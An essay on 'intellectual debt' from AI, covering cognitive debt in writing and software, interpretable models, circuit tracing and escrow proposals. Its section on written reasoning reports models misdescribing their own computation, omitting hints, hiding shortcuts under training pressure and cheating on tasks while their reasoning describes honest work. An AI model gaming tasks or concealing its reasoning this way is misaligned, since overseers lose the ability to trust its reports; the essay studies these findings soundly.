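A few weeks before these releases, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. This is Zittrain's third worry applied to mathematics, since companies decide what counts as success and prestige goes to answers.

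The medallists offered a judgment rather than a measurement, and the October cases suggest that mathematicians still want explanations for the results they care about. But there may not be enough mathematicians to explain hundreds of results arriving in a single day. A proof that nobody has read is an explanation nobody has learned, and such explanations are much more common in ordinary office and school work.

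### Essays without understanding

Teachers and employers have long treated a good essay or report as a sign that its author understands the subject. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* that this inference no longer holds, because a language model can write the text. Organisations used to take on intellectual debt deliberately and for narrow purposes, since somebody had to buy a system, install it and decide what to ask it. Now anyone who has to write something can take it on, without anybody having decided to. O'Sullivan cites a survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute in which nearly all students used generative AI to help with assessed work. He also cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, in which words that language models tend to use became abruptly more common after 2022. He thinks this matters because people find out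 what they know, and what they don't, by writing.

This differs from the problem that mainly worried Zittrain in 2019, because the explanations exist and people just haven't learned them. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay on the causes of the First World War could find those causes explained in the library, so the remedy is teaching rather than research. In the long run, though, this problem adds to Zittrain's, because the people who will be looking for new explanations in twenty years have to learn the existing ones first.

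The best-known experiment on the subject is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They had 54 people, mostly students, write short essays in three sessions while wearing headsets that recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine, and a third neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt less ownership of their essays and remembered less of them. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

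In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than practised unaided writers, and the researchers called this lasting effect "cognitive debt". But only 18 of the 54 participants completed that session, and only nine of those had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone. The practised writers had already written three essays without help, so practice could account for some of the difference.

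The result about quotation is more convincing, but it is unsurprising that people forget sentences they did not write, and remembering them doesn't test whether people understood the topic. Weaker connectivity is harder to interpret, because it may occur when people do less work, even if they haven't lost any ability. The experiment shows that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it, but it is weak evidence that they think less well afterwards.

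### Cognitive debt in software

Programmers use "cognitive debt" in a different sense. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand for present or future work. On this definition, a programmer who can't follow one part of a system has no cognitive debt as long as a colleague can. Writers on the subject also use narrower terms. "Comprehension debt" is one developer's share of the gap, and "intent debt" is the loss of the reasons behind a decision, which can happen even when the code is clear.

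The review covers 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. They describe a debt that goes unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, until something breaks. One source says a ten-minute repair becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when no one understands the system. Several sources recommend that developers explain generated code before anyone accepts it, and one describes an AI agent that quizzes developers and blocks the change until they can explain it.

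These accounts come from people who chose to write about a problem, many of them in response to the same blog post, and the researchers did not try to estimate how common it is. Experiments offer some support. In a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited in the review, people who let AI steer them completed their programming tasks but were much less able to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. *Epistemological Debt* cites similar results from Shen and Tamkin, who tested developers learning an unfamiliar code library with AI help.

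Those experiments concern people who never learned the explanation. *Epistemological Debt* adds a hypothetical case of an expert whose knowledge goes out of date. An engineer built the part of a payment system that retries failed payments, and has since approved every change an AI made to it. When customers are charged twice, she goes straight to the safeguard she designed and finds it working. But one of the AI's changes altered the safeguard's input, so it now treats each retry as a new payment. Nobody has yet measured how often this kind of thing happens. If it is common, asking senior staff to review AI-written code will protect a company less than it expects.

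*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents an economic model of where this could lead. In the model, each person's debt grows at a fixed rate every period, rises with new reliance on AI and falls with deliberate practice. People judge the risk of an AI failure by how often they have seen one, as the chicken judges the farmer in Zittrain's example. If each period without a failure lowers their estimate by a tenth, ten such periods reduce it to about 35% of where it started, while the real danger grows because they rely on AI more.

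However, Meng assumes the growth rate rather than estimating it from data. Taken literally, the equation also has the strange implication that someone who gave up AI entirely and worked unaided would still sink further into debt unless they also did special exercises. The model shows how a society could become fragile while everyone in it felt safe, but it can't show that this is happening.

Some of the programmers in the review also describe a loss of control like the one Zittrain predicted. One complains that work that used to need only a keyboard and a text editor "suddenly required a subscription to an AI model provider". The provider can raise the price or withdraw the model, which gives it some of a lender's power. But unlike the customers of Zittrain's imaginary insurer, these programmers could stop depending on the provider by learning how their own code works, if their employers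 gave them the time.

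## Whether the debt can be repaid

Programmers can usually come to understand generated code by reading it, but reading a large model's weights doesn't explain its answers, because the weights are only a very long list of numbers. The simplest way to deal with this kind of debt is to avoid relying on answers that nobody can explain.

### Models that people can read

Zittrain thinks machine learning systems that explain their answers are rare and sometimes less accurate than those that don't. He cites the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that courts, hospitals, lenders and others whose mistakes could ruin somebody's life should use interpretable models, which people can follow from the start.

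One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company keeps its formula secret. She and her colleagues had a computer search for the best short list of rules, and the list it found has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

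Rudin distrusts the usual alternative, which is to keep the opaque model and explain it afterwards. The explanation is typically a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the match were perfect, the first model would be unnecessary. Wherever the two differ, the explanation is wrong, and even when they give the same answer, they may reach it in different ways.

Rudin argues that simple models can compete because, for many problems, a great many different models predict almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The larger the set, the better the chance that at least one model in it is simple enough to read. A large set doesn't guarantee a readable model, but Rudin complains that many researchers never look for one because they assume it would be less accurate.

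Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who worked on the pneumonia predictions that rated asthma patients as low-risk, takes a milder view. In the talk *Friends don't let friends deploy black-box models* (2018), he accepts that engineers often have to trade accuracy for intelligibility, but presents a type of model that often avoids the trade. It gives each patient a score of the form f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …, where the computer learns each f from the data. Doctors can view each term as a graph, so they would see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, recognise the effect of the intensive care those patients received, and ask an engineer to change that one term. A neural network trained on the same records could learn the same pattern, but nobody could read it directly from the model.

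The law professors Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, agree with Rudin that explanations added afterwards are "fool's gold". They are less optimistic than she is about interpretable models, which may be less accurate in medicine and elsewhere, and they want people to choose openly between interpretability and accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024), cited in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, provide some evidence for this criticism of added explanations. They found that explanation methods that seemed to help in simplified tests showed no benefit in realistic ones.

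Rudin's argument is strongest for data that already come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel means nothing, and nobody has built an interpretable model that writes essays or programs as well as a chatbot. Courts can therefore avoid this debt more easily than people who want a chatbot can. Even with an interpretable model, people can see how a prediction is made without knowing why it works. Anyone can apply Rudin's three rules, but the rules don't explain why young men are arrested again, or how much of the pattern reflects where the police patrol.

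### Tracing a circuit

When nobody can read a model, interpretability researchers try to work out its reasoning afterwards. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time.

A language model turns each word of a text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. A single number rarely stands for one thing, because the model uses it for many purposes. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce part of what each layer computes, with a penalty that kept only a few of its units active at any moment. These units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing each. Haiku's replacement network had 30 million features.

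The researchers then gave features labels, such as "Texas", based on the texts that activated them most strongly. For a particular prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's next word, and drew a diagram of the largest contributions. They tested the diagram by changing features inside the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

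In one case, researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. According to their diagram of the model's computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should have made no difference.

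This partly answers Rudin. The replacement network is a second model of the kind she distrusts, but the researchers checked the explanation it produced by intervening in the original model. But they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. The method also misses part of the computation, including how the model selects the earlier words it draws on. People also supply the labels for features, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers' theories enter every stage of such work, from the choice of problem to the meaning they give a feature.

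Nobody could explain more than a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's answers at that rate. The method seems better suited to investigating a particular failure, as engineers do after a plane crash, than to repaying the debt on everything a model does.

### From the model to the world

The Dallas experiment also produced no new knowledge about Texas. The philosopher Emily Sullivan explains why understanding how a model works is different from explaining the world. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), she asks how much opacity matters and treats linking a model to the thing it models as a separate stage from explanation.

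She had made the main argument in an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She wrote that understanding usually fails because of "link uncertainty", a lack of independent evidence connecting what a model has picked up to what is really going on. She compared a network that classifies skin lesions with one said to detect sexual orientation from photos of faces. Both are opaque, but dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the first network can add to their understanding. The second network's developers suggested that hormones before birth shape the face, but the network might just as well have picked up glasses, grooming or camera angles. A perfect diagram of its workings could show which of these it used, but showing that the hormone theory was true would take separate biological research.

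Sullivan's argument is consistent with the distinction between model opacity and missing theory, which Zittrain blurs. But opacity can make it harder to check the link between a model and the phenomenon it models. A group of dermatology researchers found that their classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photo contained a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Medicine's good evidence about lesions didn't help, because the classifier's output depended partly on the ruler.

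Zittrain's phrase "answers without theory" also needs qualifying. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) draws on the philosopher Mel Andrews, who argues that machine learning is never free of theory. People decide what to measure and how to label it, and mathematicians have proved that no single method of learning from examples works best on every possible problem. Every model therefore starts with assumptions about the world. But those assumptions can leave out the mechanism that a doctor or scientist wants to know, so Zittrain's complaint still holds in a weaker form.

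Chess is a rare case in which people seem to have learned something new from inside a model. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In a study released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in the program's internal numbers that distinguished the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They discarded patterns that also appeared in human games, as well as any they could not teach to a weaker version of the program by showing it examples.

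Then they tested the remaining concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each player tried positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions based on the same concept. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and no control group, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players also learned from examples, not stated principles, so it is unclear how much of a theory they acquired.

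Chess is also an unusually easy case for Sullivan's link. The rules define the whole game, so anyone can test an idea from AlphaZero by playing it out. A biologist who found a new concept in a model of proteins would still have to test it in the laboratory.

### Reasons on request

Zittrain's 2019 statement that machine learning systems "generally cannot explain their answers in human-comprehensible terms" no longer describes chatbots. Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get a fluent reply, and many models write out pages of reasoning before they answer.

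A good explanation of why an answer is true repays the debt, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. A student can check a chatbot's account of how aspirin works against a textbook, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. But the explanation does have to describe what happened inside the model when somebody needs to know why it gave that answer, for example to find out whether it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's race.

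The Anthropic team found a simple case in which a model explained why its answer was right but not how it had reached it. Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. Circuit tracing showed one path that approximated the total and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method explains why the total is 95, but the model hadn't used it.

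A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. For this reason, Anthropic still treats reasoning transcripts cautiously in 2026 when it investigates why a model misbehaved.

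Training can make the omissions worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The report describes a training run in which the grading process had access to the model's written reasoning, so training also shaped what the model wrote there. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. It left 11.2% of them unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

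Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the real number, by the end the model was taking about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them as at the start (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The first run was small and did not produce any released model, and even at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning.

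A model's written reasoning can also become misleading without direct pressure on it. Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained freely available models on programming tasks that the models could cheat on. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty presumably had this effect because honest-sounding text was closer to what the models had written before.

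Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, and people who use it to catch shortcuts would lose a lot without it. But they have to check it against what the model does, as the Anthropic team did with its diagrams. They may also have less of it to read. In September 2026 TechCrunch, quoted on Slashdot, reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A model that does more of its reasoning this way puts less of it into words.

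### Debts nobody can repay

All these efforts depend on there being an explanation to find. David Weinberger, the philosopher whose suggestion Zittrain discusses, doubts that there always is. In his 2018 essay *Optimization over Explanation*, he wrote that some models work but "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand", according to Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*. Simplifying such a model until people could follow it would remove the detail that makes it accurate.

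Weinberger gives an imaginary example in Aeon's *Our world is a black box* (2021). A pattern of veins in the eye might predict arthritis, but only if fifty other facts about the patient have certain values, which might in turn depend on one another. Nobody could turn this into a rule that a doctor could remember and apply. Weinberger thinks the model is opaque because the body is that complicated, and that a better explanation may never come.

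He concludes that society should worry less about how a system reaches each decision and more about what its makers have optimised it for. People who know nothing about neural networks can argue about whether a driverless car should favour speed or safety, and regulators can then hold companies to the answer. This is a sensible way to govern a product, but it requires the system to pursue what its makers intended. Google's engineers presumably wanted the model to do its tasks properly, but in that training run it showed more signs of taking shortcuts and mentioned them less, and overall accuracy figures would not have shown the engineers why.

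Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, concedes that not every puzzle is like the arthritis example, and that sometimes people simply haven't found the explanation yet. He also supports work on interpretability, and writes that an explanation need only be accurate enough for the task at hand. But nobody can tell beforehand which kind of puzzle they are facing. In 1900, aspirin's effects might have seemed to have no explanation, and a researcher who accepted that would have had no reason to look for one.

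*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* gives a different reason to doubt that such debts can be repaid. Models change the things they predict. When a prosecutor's office uses a model's scores to decide which cases to pursue, staff interview more witnesses in the high-scoring cases, and the results become the data for the next model. An explanation that was right for the old data may be wrong for the new. If so, some intellectual debt can't be repaid once and for all, because the explanations need updating as the data change.

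Zittrain accepts that nature may contain patterns with no simple theory, but he argues that people are about to add more by building systems so complicated that only other AI systems can predict what they will do. Unlike the complexity of the human body, this complexity is chosen, because companies decide to connect one opaque model to another. He also points out that people who have a theory can tell when it stops working, because the facts no longer fit it. Without a theory, they may go on trusting a correlation that was only ever a coincidence.

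That answer holds even if Weinberger is right. If some intellectual debts can never be repaid, people have even more reason to know which answers are unexplained before they rely on them.

### A public balance sheet

Zittrain's balance sheet is meant to show researchers which debts have become dangerous, so that they can work on those first. It could leave out low-stakes answers, such as a pizza recipe generated by machine learning. Zittrain doesn't specify what an entry would contain, but his argument implies that it would include at least the decision the answer supports, the harm if the answer is wrong, and the other systems that depend on it. An entry would also have to state what kind of explanation is missing, because explaining an opaque model takes interpretability research, while explaining how a drug works takes pharmacology.

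A list would not be enough when the model itself is secret, so Zittrain proposes "academic mirroring and escrow" for hidden data sets and algorithms once the public relies on them enough. Institutions such as universities or libraries would hold copies so that researchers could look for the missing explanation. He compares this with patents, which inventors get only by publishing how their inventions work, and with building departments that make renovation plans for private buildings public.

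Companies would probably resist handing over a copy, because Zittrain offers them nothing in return. A patent holder gives up secrecy in exchange for about twenty years of legal protection, whereas a company that relies on trade secrecy keeps its advantage for as long as the secret lasts. Confidential escrow might reduce this resistance, since software suppliers already deposit code with third parties in case the supplier goes bankrupt, but it would probably have to be compulsory. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that mistrust of intellectual debt is unlikely to produce strong restrictions without regulators.

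Escrow could expose medical records in training data, and a stolen copy of a model would make it easier to construct adversarial examples. Rudin counts a model as a black box if a company hides it or if it is too complicated for anyone to understand. Depositing COMPAS with a university could quickly solve the problem of secrecy, but depositing a large language model would only let more people try to understand it, and many universities could not afford the computers to do that at scale.

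Governments have begun to require something like the list, but not the escrow. Since 2024, British government policy, rather than statute, has required central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, each record gives the tool's purpose, owner and supplier, the data behind it, how staff use its output, and the main risks. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement was announced, although a batch of records followed within weeks.

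The standard covers some of what Zittrain asks for, since it lets the public see where a tool is used and for what purpose. It doesn't apply to private insurers, employers or hospitals, and departments can withhold sensitive details. No university receives a copy of the model or its data. A department has to describe in general terms how its tool works, but it doesn't have to say whether anyone can explain why the answers are right. It also doesn't have to find out which other systems depend on those answers.
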